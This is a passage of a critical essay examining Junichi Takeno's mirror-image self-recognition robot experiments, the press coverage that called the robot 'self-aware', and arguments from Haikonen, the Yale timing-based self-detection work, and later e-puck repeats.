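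### One set of rounded numbers

In his 2008 account, Takeno gives one approximate percentage for each partner. He does not say how many times he ran each experiment, how many steps a run lasted or how much the rate varied between runs, and he reports no statistical test.

High agreement is much more likely to occur by chance in a short run than in a long one. A partner that agrees with the robot half the time on average would agree on at least seven steps out of ten in about 17% of ten-step runs. It would reach 60%, the threshold Takeno later gave for judging a partner to be the self, in about 38% of them. Over a hundred steps, the same partner would almost never reach 70%.

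These calculations treat each step as independent, like a coin toss. But a robot that is moving forward now will probably still be moving forward a fiftieth of a second later. A hundred consecutive steps may therefore contain only a few independent pieces of evidence, so a long recording may be less convincing than it looks.

Takeno's remark that the three values never crossed is some evidence that the order was stable. The evidence would be strong if he repeated each experiment many times, but much weaker if each line came from a single run. The same machine served as both the controlled robot and the other robot, which was a reasonable choice because it rules out different hardware as the reason for the gap between those two. But a slow motor or weak sensor in that one machine might explain the gap between the mirror and the real partners. Running each experiment twenty times, and rotating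 several Kheperas through each role, would have resolved most of these doubts with little extra work.

The order is still expected and credible, because a robot should agree more often with something that moves exactly when it does than with something that reacts to it. But the published figures cannot show how reliably this robot could tell the two apart.

### A plain wall

In all four conditions, the partner was a moving robot or, at least to a person, looked like one. No condition used a stationary partner, such as a plain wall or a sheet of white card. This is the most important missing control, because a mirror may not look much like a robot to an infrared sensor.

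When the robot shines infrared at a mirror, much of the light it measures is its own, reflected straight back. The reading rises as the robot drives forward and falls as it backs away. The same happens in front of a white wall. In both cases, the robot's own movement causes every change, without delay.

A robot could in principle notice that a reflection approaches twice as fast as a wall. If the robot is 5 cm from a mirror, its reflection appears to be 10 cm away, and moving forward 1 cm brings the reflection 2 cm closer. But this shortens the apparent distance by a fifth, from 10 cm to 8 cm, and the same move towards a wall 5 cm away would also shorten the distance by a fifth, to 4 cm. The sensor measures brightness, which depends on the surface as well as the distance, so its readings might change in much the same way for a mirror as for a duller wall at the same distance as the mirror.

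Takeno needed a baseline, like Gallup's count of touches without a mirror, to show how often the labels agree when the robot faces only a wall, with nothing to recognise. The network might label the wall as a stopped partner. The coincidence rate would then be low whenever the robot moved, which would be good evidence that the robot was detecting more than a nearby surface. But if the network labelled the rising signal as a partner coming forward, the rate would be high, and by Takeno's rule the robot would be recognising the wall as itself.

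Two other controls would have been useful. One is a robot that plays back movements recorded in an earlier session, which would show whether the score depends on the partner responding in real time or only on similar movement. The other is a partner that moves in time with the self robot but has a different shape or colour. If it scored as well as the reflection, the result would clearly depend on movement and not on the robot recognising its own body.

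### No mark to find

Takeno cites Gallup's mirror test as the background to his work, but his robot had no mark on its body to discover in the mirror. The experiment ended with the match, and Takeno does not describe the robot using its reflection for anything else, such as finding an object behind it or checking the position of its wheels.

The two tests also differ in how the result was determined. Gallup's observers counted touches that anyone in the room could have seen. In Takeno's experiment, the blue light showed the result of a comparison made by the robot's own program, so it was not separate evidence that the robot understood what it was looking at.

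A proper mark test would be difficult with this robot. Tape on its body would hardly change the infrared reflected from the mirror, and the robot had no record of its usual appearance for comparison. It also had no arm to remove the tape. A fairer test would use a robot with a camera and an arm, and would first let it watch itself in a mirror for a while, as Gallup's chimpanzees did. The experimenters would then add the mark while the robot was switched off and see whether it reached for the right place on its own body without being programmed to look for marks.

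## Press reports and Takeno's response, from December 2005

The paper on the mirror experiments, *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot*, went online on 12 December 2005, almost six months after the conference in Finland. Nine days later Discovery News, the news site of the American television channel, published Staedter's article "Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness". The site had already covered Takeno in *Robot In Touch with Its Emotions* (2005), an article about Kansei, a talking robot with motors that pull its artificial skin into facial expressions. That may be why Staedter wrote that the mirror robot's technology could lead to machines that express emotions, although the experiments did not involve emotion.

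### What Staedter reported

Staedter's text was more careful than the headline. She called the robot a big step towards self-aware robots, which implies that nobody had built one yet. But she described only two experiments, one with the mirror and one with a second robot, and gave a figure only for the mirror, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

She used the red, green and blue lights, which she wrote were connected to artificial neurons, to explain what was happening inside the robot. She took the blue flashes to mean that the robot "understood" that the other one was imitating it. The lights could show only which labels the program had produced, so "understood" was an interpretation.

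The only outside expert she quoted, Thomas Bock of the Technical University of Munich, said that the innovative part was "the independent nodes in the hierarchical levels that can be linked and activated". This praises the way Takeno connected his modules but does not imply that the robot was conscious.

Takeno told Staedter that imitation is the best evidence of consciousness, because an imitator has to see a behaviour in another and instantly transfer it to itself. She probably reported him correctly, since Inaba and Takeno had defined imitation in almost the same way. But the standard is too generous. A toy parrot that records a sentence and plays it back also picks up a behaviour and reproduces it, and nobody thinks the toy is conscious. Takeno could reply that the toy does not recognise what it copies, but then copying would only be a sign of the recognition that is the actual evidence.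 His standard would also make the mirror unnecessary, because the robot imitated other robots too and so would have counted as conscious before it faced its reflection.

### How 70% agreement became 70% recognition

Takeno's figure of about 70% for the mirror was a coincidence rate, which measures agreement. Staedter instead reported a recognition rate, writing that "70 percent of the time, the robot understood that the mirror image was itself".

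The recognition rate is how often the robot judges correctly. To make each judgement, the robot compared the coincidence rate with a threshold, which Takeno later put at 60%. If the coincidence rate at the mirror was always close to 70%, the robot would have judged the reflection to be itself every time, for a recognition rate of 100%. With a threshold of 80%, the same movements would have given a recognition rate of 0%.

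On Staedter's reading, 70% agreement meant that the robot understood the reflection to be itself 70% of the time. But 50% agreement with the other robot would then also mean that it mistook that robot for itself half the time. Such a robot would be poor at telling itself apart from another, which is the ability that Staedter's article credits it with.

The robot's accuracy would depend on how long it watches before deciding. To illustrate, the table shows how often a partner would reach the 60% threshold if each step were independent of the last, which is not true of real movements.

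| Partner | Coincidence rate | Judged to be the self after 10 steps | Judged to be the self after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 70% | 85% | 99% |
| Controlled robot | 60% | 63% | 54% |
| Other robot | 50% | 38% | 3% |

The coincidence rate for the mirror is 70% in both cases, but the recognition rate is 85% in one and 99% in the other. The bottom row matters as much as the top one, because a robot that judged everything to be itself would recognise its reflection every time. Takeno published no count of verdicts for any partner, so nobody can calculate the real recognition rate from his figures.

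Staedter may not have been the first to confuse the two quantities. Takeno called the coincidence rate the "success rate", meaning success at imitating, but a reader could easily take it to mean success at recognising. Komatsu and Takeno themselves moved from one meaning to the other in 2010, when they reported a coincidence rate of about 95% for a newer robot and then wrote that it "cognizes mirror images with a high success rate of 95%". The blogger at Conscious Robots likewise credited the original robots with passing the mirror test "with an accuracy of 70%".

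In the abstract of a talk, which a blogger reposted as *Japanese Robot is Self-aware* (2010), Takeno gave a success rate of about 70% for the imitation but still concluded that the robot discovers its mirror image "100% physically". These statements can both be true, because the 70% refers to agreement during imitation and the 100% refers to the verdict that the image is the robot's own.

Staedter ended by reporting that Takeno hoped to reach 100% within a year. If Takeno meant agreement, his target was one he later considered impossible, since he argued in 2008 that natural interference will always keep the coincidence rate below 100%. The robot may already have been close to 100% if he meant recognition.

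### The conflict over the blue light

Staedter's remark that the blue light flashed less often at the mirror than in other experiments conflicts with Takeno's 2008 paper, in which agreement was highest at the mirror. She and Takeno also seem to have understood the light differently. In Staedter's account, blue is a response to another robot, so fewer flashes might suggest that the robot had noticed there was no other robot in front of it. In Takeno's account, every flash counts as evidence that the partner is the robot itself.

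Both accounts could be accurate if Staedter was describing the number of flashes and Takeno the time the light was on. For example, if the labels agree seven times in a row during ten steps at the mirror, the light comes on once and stays on for 70% of the time. If they agree on every second step during ten steps with the other robot, the light flashes five times but is on for only 50% of the time. An observer would then see more flashing with the other robot, despite the lower agreement. This is a guess, because neither described the flashes in enough detail to check it.

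Other evidence supports Takeno's order but does not explain Staedter's sentence. Inaba and Takeno's conjecture about small differences predicts high agreement at a mirror, where Komatsu and Takeno found the highest rate with their newer robots. Takeno wrote in 2008 that he had reconsidered his results in light of comments made since the article, but he did not address Staedter's sentence.

Takeno linked to videos of the mirror experiment and the experiment with the controlled robot, which he said would be available until 2013. Timing the blue light in both recordings would have been a simple check. He listed no video of the other robot.

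### How the story spread

The day after Staedter's article appeared, the blog Boing Boing reported that the robot could recognise itself in the mirror and called this "arguably a step toward self-awareness". The writer put "understood" in quotation marks, which Staedter had not done, but left out the 70% figure, so readers would not have known that the result was imperfect.

Other sites mostly copied Staedter's article. We Make Money Not Art's *Self-aware robot* repeated several of her sentences almost word for word, after a story about an AIBO robot dog that had treated a mirror as an obstacle. On 6 January 2006, a mailing list member reposted Staedter's article and joked that it was time to buy a book on surviving a robot uprising.

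The boldest claim appeared on the technology site TechRadar, where Lytle wrote in *Self-aware robot may help restore lost limbs* that researchers had "perfected" an artificially conscious robot that could recognise itself "almost 100 per cent of the time". The story is undated, so the figure is hard to trace. Lytle may have meant Takeno's claim of complete success, or the 95% that the group later reported for its newer robots. The original robot's coincidence rate was still 70% in Takeno's 2008 paper, so the higher figure is not evidence that this robot had improved.

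Lytle's main subject was artificial limbs. He described how a mirror can make people who have lost an arm or leg feel that they have two again, and suggested that the robot's technology might one day produce limbs that feel and respond like real ones. Takeno proposed that people might accept a sufficiently capable artificial limb as their own, but accepting a limb is different from having sensation in it. An artificial hand that could feel would need touch sensors and a way to pass their signals to the nervous system, and the mirror robot had neither.

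In his 2018 statement for Meiji University, Takeno described wider coverage than a web article and its copies. He recalled that the Discovery Channel broadcast the results first, that Reuters and the Associated Press reported them, and that the German science programme *Planetopia* and several Japanese programmes followed. In 2006, however, he had attributed the Discovery story to the channel's website.

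Takeno also thought the world's media paid attention because they agreed with him that people need robots with human consciousness as partners. The early coverage gives little support for this. Staedter and the bloggers were interested in a machine that seemed to know itself, and many of their readers did not believe that it knew itself.

### What readers objected to

On the day the article appeared, the technology forum Slashdot opened a discussion of it that drew 362 comments. The commenters were members of the public, and most had only Staedter's article as a source, but some found real weaknesses in the claim.

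Several of their objections were about this robot. One commenter argued that it had shown only that it could detect which of two images its movements affected. If it had been controlling a traffic light, the commenter said, nobody would conclude that its sense of self included the light. Another pointed out that a robot with a completely different body could fool it by copying its movements. A third asked whether the robots would still recognise themselves if someone secretly put a goatee on them, a test much like Gallup's mark test.

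A robot could learn that the traffic light changes whenever the robot sends a command. That would be useful information about what it controls, but it would still need some further reason to treat the light as part of itself. The same objection applies equally to the controlled robot, which Takeno regarded as part of the self because it obeyed commands through a cable.

Other commenters objected to mirror tests in general, pointing out that people born blind become self-aware without ever seeing their reflection, and that an animal might fail only because it does not understand mirrors. These are reasons not to read too much into a failure, so they do not count against a robot whose builders say it passed. One commenter argued that nobody can prove any other being is self-aware, which would be as much a problem for claims about chimpanzees as for claims about Takeno's robot.

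Some of the criticism was mistaken. One reader assumed that the robot recognised features of its own "face" as a security system does, but it had only infrared sensors and no picture of itself. Others defended the work as a first step, since a robot that cannot distinguish itself from others could hardly become self-aware. That is a reasonable argument for the research, but it does not justify the headline.

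### Takeno's answers

Takeno replied to the public in a booklet dated 1 August 2006, *The Self-Aware Robot: A Response to Reactions to Discovery News*. His 2008 paper dates the booklet to August 2005, which must be a slip, because the Discovery News article came out four months after that. In the booklet, he wrote that more than 26,000 websites had carried items about the robot within a couple of weeks, but he did not explain how he had counted them. He also claimed fourth place on Google for the keyword "self-aware" more than six months later, apparently among about 120 million results. Even if both figures are right, they measure interest in the story and add no evidence about the robot, since thousands of sites were repeating one article.

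Takeno acknowledged that opinion was divided and promised to summarise the main views and answer people's questions. The booklet ends with a section of answers, and his 2012 book has an appendix on the same subject. He also planned chapters on free will and on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. In the book, he evaluates whether the robot deserves to be called self-aware, because websites had cited his experiments as demonstrations that it was.

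In the booklet, he took up the objection that science cannot study awareness because it is subjective. He answered that psychologists once only described how people respond to stimuli, but from the 1960s they found ways to study what happens in between. In one experiment, people took longer to say whether a number belonged to a set they had been given when the set had more digits to check. Psychologists could use these reaction times to study a mental process that nobody could observe directly. Brain scanners later showed which parts of the brain were active.

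The reaction-time experiment is a good answer to anyone who thinks science cannot study the mind. It shows how people search their memory, which concerns access consciousness, but it doesn't explain why the search feels like anything to them. The objection was about that feeling, or phenomenal consciousness. Takeno recognised that critics still thought the subjective side of consciousness had no scientific basis, and he turned to Husserl's phenomenology for a method of studying it.

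In his 2008 paper, Takeno responded more directly to the worry about a robot that copies well. Without attributing the question to any particular critic, he asked whether the robot could distinguish itself from any other robot, and answered that it could not. If the other robot moved and sensed better than it did, he wrote, the robot would judge the other to be part of itself. He added that no robot, however advanced, could outperform the mirror image.

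That is true of timing, since nothing can respond faster than a reflection. But a partner can be mistaken for the self if it reaches the 60% threshold, even if it does not outperform the reflection. The controlled robot was already at about 60%.

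## Simpler machines and the objection to the mirror test, 2004–2010

In 2004, the year of Takeno's first successful mirror experiment, Philipp Michel, Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati published *Motion-Based Robotic Self-Recognition*, about a robot at Yale University that could pick out its own movements. The robot had no conscious system and did not imitate anyone, so comparing it with Takeno's robot gives some idea of how much of his result depended on his theory.

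### A robot that learned its own delay

A robot's camera does not show its arm moving at the instant the robot sends the command. The motors take time to start and the software takes time to process the picture, so there is always a delay, which varies within limits. Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020), who proposed a mirror test for chatbots and reviewed earlier work on robots, explain that the Yale robot learned these limits as a "characteristic time window". It could then sort what it saw in three steps:

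1. The robot sends a movement command and notes the time.
2. It watches for motion and measures how long after the command each motion begins.
3. It labels motion that begins inside the window as its own, and any other motion as something else's.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the window runs from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a command. A person nearby who starts a new movement every two seconds on average, at random moments, will start one inside the window after about one command in ten. The chance of this happening three times in a row is about one in a thousand. The robot's own arm starts moving inside the window every time, so a few commands are enough to tell it from the person with confidence.

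Takeno's robot had a harder task because it imitated its partner, which made the two behave more alike. The Yale robot set the timing of its own movements, so a partner that was not copying it would move at the same moments only by chance.

Oktar and colleagues credit the Yale robot with "a certain level of self-recognition". They also object that two robots of the same make will have very similar delays, so the robot would have little chance of telling them apart. The similarity matters only if both robots start moving at about the same moments, and even then their movements may differ. *BrainCog* (2022) describes an experiment in which three identical robots moved their arms randomly in front of a mirror at the same time. Each could identify its own reflection by comparing the motion it saw with the motion it predicted from its arm angles.

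Gold and Scassellati, in *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, showed that the timing method also works with a mirror. The arm's reflection starts moving when the arm does, so its motion falls inside the time window and the robot labels the reflection as its own. But the robot gives its real arm the same label for the same reason, so it cannot distinguish the arm from its image by timing alone.

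Hoffmann and colleagues describe a later version of the robot as reasoning about the possible causes of each movement. It first learned a model of itself by watching its own actions, then calculated how likely a movement was if the moving thing was part of itself and how likely if it was another person. After a few movements in front of a mirror, the probability that the reflected arm was "self" rose almost to 1. A robot that accumulates evidence this way should be harder to fool with a mimic, because anything the mimic did independently before it began copying remains evidence that it is not part of the robot.

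According to Oktar and colleagues, the Yale researchers suggested that the mirror test may measure only how well an agent adapts to a new kind of visual feedback, rather than self-awareness. They also pointed out that their robot recognised its reflection without any real social understanding, which some psychologists consider necessary. The robot did this without imitation too, which poses a difficulty for Takeno's belief that people come to recognise themselves and others by imitating.

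*Self Detection In Robots* uses the more cautious term "self-detection" for what timing provides, and distinguishes it from self-recognition, which requires considerably more. Self-detection could be useful in a robot made of many identical units. If one unit broke down, the robot could check whether that unit was still attached by watching whether it moved when another unit's motors ran. Few people would call this self-consciousness, although the robot would be using the same timing cue as the robot at the mirror.

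### Haikonen's argument

Some people had proposed using the mirror test to find out whether a machine was self-conscious. The Finnish engineer Pentti Haikonen replied in *Reflections of Consciousness* (2007) that very simple machinery can pass the test, so passing it does not demonstrate self-consciousness.

Takeno claimed that his robot could tell its reflection from another robot of the same type, but a simple box could make the same distinction. The box would contain a lamp, a small circuit and a light sensor shielded from the lamp's direct light. The lamp flashes at irregular intervals, and the circuit checks whether the sensor detects light exactly when the lamp is on. In front of a mirror, the detected light matches the flashes, and the box turns on a green light that means "self". In front of an identical box flashing at its own irregular intervals, the detected light does not match,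 and the green light stays off.

Engineers had seen something similar long before. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reproduces part of a May 1950 *Scientific American* article about small light-seeking robots built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter. Each had a lamp on its head that went out whenever its light sensor detected enough light. At a mirror, the robot headed for the reflection of its own lamp, which made the lamp go out. Without that light, the lamp came on again and the cycle repeated, so the robot stayed there flickering "like a clumsy Narcissus".

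The article lists this behaviour under the heading "Self-recognition", but adds that a white surface can also trigger it. A machine that responds to a wall as it does to its reflection has not recognised itself in any useful sense. Takeno never reported testing his robot with a wall.

A camera would not solve the problem. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2012) wrote that it would be "trivially easy" to program a robot to compare its camera's view with an image of itself and light an LED if they match. He was discussing tests of self-awareness in general. Takeno's robot had no such image, but its test also ended with a program making a comparison and turning on an LED.

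Haikonen's argument works if the simple machine passes the test and is not self-conscious. Gallup could deny that it passes. He and his colleagues rejected the trained pigeons because the experimenters had taught them the response that counts as a pass. The simple machine has the same defect, and it has no mark to find. Takeno could not easily use this defence, because his robot had no mark to find either and he had built in the comparison that produced its verdict. He could instead have accepted that the simple machine is self-conscious, but then the term would apply to many household devices.

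However, Haikonen's argument leaves open whether a particular robot that passes the test is self-conscious. Similarly, a fever can have many causes, so it neither proves that a patient has malaria nor rules it out. The argument also has less force against the test as applied to chimpanzees, because nobody designed them to pass it.

In the same paper, Haikonen outlined more complex machinery that would pass the mirror test and that he thought could be considered self-conscious. Since the simple machines would also pass, the case for the complex one would have to come from its design. Takeno's robot likewise needs support from something other than the mirror test.

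In a later chapter, Haikonen listed Takeno among the people who had "done important research" in robotics relevant to consciousness, and wrote that conscious robots should be "just around the corner".

### Takeno's reply

Takeno replied in his 2008 paper, where he classed the work of Gold and Haikonen as engineering-based, an approach in which a builder reaches a goal without explaining human consciousness. He wrote that these researchers claimed success in the mirror test, but that it was "absolutely impossible" to account for human cognition and consciousness this way. He grouped his own work with that of Jun Tani, Mitsuo Kawato and Igor Aleksander, who in his view treated consciousness as a physical phenomenon.

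The label does not suit Haikonen very well. He distrusted the mirror test because simple machinery could pass it, but he then outlined a machine that might be self-conscious. Takeno does not discuss either point.

He was right that behaviour isn't the only thing that matters. Oktar and colleagues cite the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine, which stores every sensible conversation and answers by looking up the next line. It could pass the Turing test with no more intelligence than a jukebox. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) applies similar reasoning to the mirror test. A computer could be programmed to behave as the test requires without recognising itself, so a pass might reveal self-awareness only if we knew that the program "was defined in a certain way".

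That helps Takeno, because it makes a robot's internal design relevant. But his own design may have been similar to Block's machine, which stores an answer for every conversation. If his imitation module had only 27 situations to learn, like the one that the engineers in Jordan built, it could have stored an answer for each.

In his reply, Takeno conceded Haikonen's main point. He wrote that a program with no relationship to consciousness can "most certainly" carry out the functions of human cognition and consciousness. If so, performing one of those functions at a mirror does not show that a robot is conscious. Takeno added that mirror image cognition is very difficult to build, but difficulty is not evidence of consciousness either. The box with the lamp also suggests that some versions are easy to build.

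The effect on the evidence can be written as a formula:

```
odds after a pass = odds before × (P₁ / P₂)

P₁ = the chance that a conscious robot would pass
P₂ = the chance that an unconscious robot would pass
```

Engineers can build an unconscious robot specifically to pass the mirror test, so P₂, the chance that an unconscious robot passes, can be close to 1. P₁, the chance that a conscious robot passes, cannot be higher than 1, so a pass barely raises the odds that the robot is conscious. Someone who gave Takeno's robot one chance in a thousand of being conscious before the experiment should give it about the same chance afterwards. With chimpanzees, P₂ is the chance that an animal without a self-concept would reach for the mark untrained. That chance is plausibly much lower, so a pass is better evidence.

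Takeno's reply therefore makes the case for consciousness depend on the robot's architecture rather than its behaviour. If the simple machines are unconscious because they lack a conscious system, then that system must be what makes his robot conscious, and the mirror result no longer independently supports the claim that it does. The only remaining support is the theory, which Takeno had fitted to known facts about consciousness. The mirror experiment still shows that his network could run on a real robot and perform the task.

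### Copernicus and the promise of new hypotheses

Takeno also defended his approach by arguing that engineering produces only a component and almost no wider hypotheses, while a conscious system might explain the principle of consciousness as a whole. He compared his choice to preferring Copernicus's Sun-centred theory over the older Earth-centred one.

At first, the Earth-centred and Sun-centred theories both predicted the positions of the planets reasonably well. But only the Sun-centred theory predicted that Venus would show a full set of phases, like the Moon's. Galileo saw those phases through his telescope, and the Earth-centred theory could not explain them. Takeno needed a similar observation, one that his theory predicted and that a simple timing device could not produce. Picking out a reflection does not meet that requirement, because the Yale robot could do it too.

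The hypotheses Takeno drew from his experiments have the same weakness. For example, one could draw his idea about accepting artificial limbs just as readily from the Yale robot, which would label any limb as its own if the limb moved at the right time after a command. The hypothesis comes from matching movements and does not depend on MoNADs.

Takeno's complaint about engineering has some merit as a comment on the field. Hoffmann and colleagues also thought that most earlier work on self-recognition in robots was "largely engineered". In response, they drew on psychology to break the mark test down into the abilities it requires, and built a robot on that basis. Experiments could show whether a model of this kind is wrong about people. For example, they recommended studying in detail how infants and animals reach for the mark.

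In *Apophatic science*, Bridewell and Isaac (2021) suggest a different use for machines like Takeno's. In their method, researchers build increasingly capable models of the behaviour associated with consciousness and assume each time that the model is not conscious. Each success then counts as evidence that the model's mechanism is not enough to explain consciousness. By this method, a robot that picks out its reflection by matching movements would show that self-consciousness takes more than matching movements.

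This doesn't refute Takeno, because Bridewell and Isaac adopt the assumption as a rule of method without claiming to have proved it. But they also warn against defining consciousness as something outsiders can measure, since research then explains only a stand-in for subjective experience. Takeno runs that risk by defining consciousness as consistency.

### What critics said about Takeno himself

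Very little published criticism mentions Takeno by name. Apart from comments by members of the public, the clearest example is a short 2010 blog post by Raúl Arrabales, a machine consciousness researcher who wrote for Conscious Robots. Hoffmann and colleagues' survey of robots at mirrors does not mention Takeno, nor does a shorter one by Oktar and colleagues. The researchers may not have come across his work or thought it relevant, so the omission should not count as a judgement against him. Winfield's and Haikonen's arguments concern mirror tests in general, so they also apply to his robot.

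Arrabales was a fairly sympathetic reader. He described the mirror test as a specific test of self-recognition, and his list of species that had passed it was generous, including rhesus monkeys, rats and octopuses. Even so, he credited Takeno's robots only with access consciousness of the image they recognised. He gave no reasons for attributing this to them or for denying them self-consciousness.

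It isn't clear that the robot deserved even that. Access consciousness depends on what a system can do with its information, and the robot handled three pieces of information that Arrabales could have had in mind:

| Information | What it affected |
|---|---|
| The partner's movement, such as "forward" | The motors, which copied it, and the comparison behind the blue light |
| Whether the two movements agreed | The blue light and the recorded coincidence rate |
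| The verdict that the partner was the self | Apparently nothing beyond the verdict itself |

The robot made the most use of the first. It could act on its partner's movement, and in that thin sense had access to the movement. But it could do the same when its partner was another robot, so this has nothing to do with recognising itself. A Slashdot commenter made a similar point in 2005, writing that the robot had not even reached "hey, that's me", only "that's performing the same pattern as I am doing".

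Self-recognition would depend on the verdict, but the robot apparently made no use of the verdict. Block, who introduced the term access consciousness, applied it to information that a system can use freely in reasoning and in deciding what to do. One fixed connection does not make information available in this way. A thermostat uses the temperature to control the boiler and shows it on a display, but few people would say that the thermostat is conscious of the temperature in any sense.

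A better test would require the robot to use the verdict in several ways. For instance, it might have to drive other robots away from its charger but ignore its own reflection, and use the reflection to notice an obstacle behind it. If the robot could do both, and then use the same verdict in a new task that nobody had programmed or trained it for, there would be a much stronger case that it had access to the fact that the reflection was its own.

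## The claim of 100% success and the repeat with new robots, 2008–2010

Takeno put "100%" in the title of his 2008 paper, although his robot's coincidence rate at the mirror was still about 70%. He based the 100% figure on an argument about how the partners ranked.

### From an obedient robot to 100%

The argument has four steps:

1. The controlled robot is part of the self, because a cable joins it to the self robot and it moves as the self robot instructs.
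2. The mirror image always had a higher coincidence rate than the controlled robot.
3. The mirror image is therefore closer to the self than a part of the self is.
4. The robot's recognition of this is complete, so mirror image cognition has succeeded 100%.

Takeno wrote that the robot's recognition of the image as "closer to the self than part of the self" had reached 100%. His evidence is that the mirror's rate always stayed above the controlled robot's, so the 100% describes how consistently the mirror's rate was higher, not how high that rate was. Rates of 40%, 35% and 30% would have supported the same claim.

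The three partners would fall in this order by chance one time in six. They would do so in all of three separate sets of experiments only about one time in 200, but the number of sets is unknown.

The argument goes wrong between the second step and the third. The controlled robot counts as part of the self because it obeys, not because of its coincidence rate, so the mirror image's higher coincidence rate proves very little. A man's shadow follows his movements more closely than a numb leg does, but the leg is still part of him and the shadow is not.

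The robot also may not have made the comparison itself. It faced one partner at a time, and Takeno compared the rates afterwards. The robot could have compared them only if someone had put the controlled robot's rate into its program as a standard.

Takeno called the mirror image a special "other" that gives the robot a sense that the image is part of its own body. This conclusion is odd in any case, because a robot that really took its reflection for part of its body would have misunderstood the mirror. People normally treat their reflection as an image of their body. A woman who sees ink on her reflection, for example, wipes her own cheek and not the glass, and the mark test checks for this understanding.

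He did have some evidence from people. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran relieved phantom pain with a mirror box, in which the reflection of a patient's remaining hand appears where the missing one would be. Takeno thought his theory explained why this works. The therapy suggests that a reflection can feel like part of one's body, but the patients know they are looking at a mirror, so this feeling is different from recognising a reflection.

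Takeno also claimed support for the theory of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan that infants establish a self in stages as they recognise their reflection. But in Takeno's own theory, an infant must be able to tell its own behaviour from other people's before it can recognise itself in a mirror. His robot could make this distinction from the start, so it could not show how a self might develop in front of a mirror.

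### A threshold taken from the controlled robot

The robot needed a threshold to judge a single partner. Takeno set it at 60% and explained that the judgement is based on the coincidence rate of the "part of the body". This term refers to the controlled robot, which scored about 60%, so he apparently used its score as the threshold.

Takeno does not say when he chose the threshold. The abstract of *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot* mentions "a given evaluation method" for telling the mirror from the other conditions but gives no number. If the threshold came from the controlled robot's score, he must have set it after seeing at least some of the results.

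The mirror scored about 70% and the other robot about 50%, so any threshold between those figures would have separated them. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing both scores can therefore always get a successful result. Takeno could have avoided this problem by setting the threshold in one set of experiments and testing it in another.

The controlled robot's rate is right at the threshold. Takeno wrote in one place that the partner counts as the self when its rate "exceeds" the threshold, and in another that 60% or above is enough. At exactly 60%, the partner counts as the self under the second rule but not under the first. If the threshold is the controlled robot's typical score, that robot will fall below it roughly half the time, and the self robot would keep switching between classifying it as its "hand" and as another robot.

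A single threshold also blurs a distinction the group had wanted to draw. In 2005 they set out to tell the mirror image from all three other partners, including the controlled robot. Under the 2008 rule, a controlled robot that reaches 60% counts as "self", just as the mirror image does.

Since natural interference always keeps the coincidence rate below 100%, Takeno suggested that human recognition is always uncertain too. People cannot always feel whether one point or two are touching their skin, for instance, and doctors sometimes make the wrong diagnosis. He was puzzled that people still feel certain of their own existence, which he called an illusion of reality.

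Takeno's robot offers only a small part of an answer. Its threshold turns an uncertain measurement into a definite result, but producing a definite result is not the same as feeling certain. A smoke alarm does the same thing when it either sounds or stays silent, however hazy the air is.

### "No, it can't"

Takeno claimed 100% success only on the condition that all the robots had the same "normalized functional specifications". He needed this condition because, as he admitted, the robot could mistake a more capable robot for part of itself.

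This candid answer narrows the claim a good deal. But capability is not quite the right limit, because the problem is a robot that imitates well. A faster and more perceptive robot that acted independently would match the self robot no better than a slow one.

From this weakness Takeno derived what he called the Artificial Limb Hypothesis, which holds that a person's brain should accept an artificial limb that outperforms the body as a real part of the self, even though the limb is not alive. He expected people who have lost limbs to welcome this, and he had named artificial limbs as one of the main reasons to study consciousness.

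The step from the robot to the patient is large. The robot makes a mistake when it judges another machine to be itself, and Takeno's hypothesis depends on a human brain making the same mistake and the patient benefiting from it. "Outperforms" is also the wrong word for what the experiments measured, because an artificial arm could be much stronger than a natural one and still have a poor coincidence rate if it responded half a second late.

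A better version of the hypothesis would be that people accept an artificial limb more readily the more closely its movements follow their intentions. Researchers could test that by delaying an artificial hand's movements and asking patients when it stops feeling like theirs. Two years later, Takeno's group tried something similar on a robot.

### New robots with more modules

In 2010 Komatsu and Takeno reported repeating the mirror experiments with the e-puck, another small commercial wheeled robot. Like the Khepera II, it detected its partner by infrared and could advance, stop or back up. It also had a touch sensor on the front to detect collisions with the mirror.

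The conscious system now had six modules instead of three:

- **Imitation** copied the partner's behaviour.
- **Pain** responded when the robot hit the mirror.
- **Solitude** responded when the robot strayed so far from the mirror that it lost its image.
- **Pleasant** and **Unpleasant** used the output of the pain and solitude modules, and whether the imitation had succeeded.
- **Association** combined the results and sent instructions back down to the other modules.

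Komatsu and Takeno tested four partners. The coincidence rate was about 95% for the mirror image, 76% for a robot controlled through a cable, 36% for the same robot when they delayed its commands, and 49% for another robot with its own conscious system. They did not include a robot that moved at random.

Komatsu and Takeno do not mention a threshold, but the old one of 60% does well on the new scores. It would class the mirror image and the ordinary controlled robot as the self, and the other robot as another. This is better evidence than the 2008 result because Takeno had published the threshold before these figures appeared. The test is not demanding, though, since any threshold between 50% and 95% would also have separated the mirror image from the other robot.

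The new results fit the 100% argument less well. The 2008 argument required the mirror image to score higher than the controlled robot at all times. But Komatsu and Takeno write that the controlled robot's rate was temporarily higher than the mirror's, before it sank as the two robots fell out of step. The mirror experiment had begun with some false detections and then ran steadily. This looks like an ordinary problem at the start of a run, but it still matters to the argument, because for a while the controlled robot, which was treated as part of the body, was closer to the self than the mirror image was.

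Komatsu and Takeno concluded that their system could generate conscious functions "universally on all types of robots". They had tried it on two types, both small wheeled machines with infrared sensors and the same three movements. A robot with legs, or with a camera and an arm, would have been a better test.

### What "pain" and "solitude" are in the machine

Shoubaky and Sharari's account of a nearly identical system shows what these words refer to. Their robot was a Khepera II, whose motor controller compares the speed of the wheels with the speed set by the program. When something holds the wheels back, the difference grows, and they called that difference "pain". They used "solitude" for an infrared reading that showed nothing nearby.

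The feeling modules translated these readings into strings of three bits:

| Label | Bits |
|---|---|
| No pain | 000 |
| A little pain | 100 |
| Pain | 011 |
| Lots of pain | 111 |

A programmer supplied the correct label for each of 32 input patterns. Shoubaky and Sharari also describe how the robot should behave at a mirror. As it advances, its reflection does too, and the robot keeps imitating the reflection until the two collide. The wheels slow down, the pain module produces its label, the discomfort module responds, and the association module makes the robot retreat.

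That is a sensible way to stop a robot from pushing against a mirror. The first robot already had something similar in its distance module. The newer system used more emotional names for its reactions to some of the same problems.

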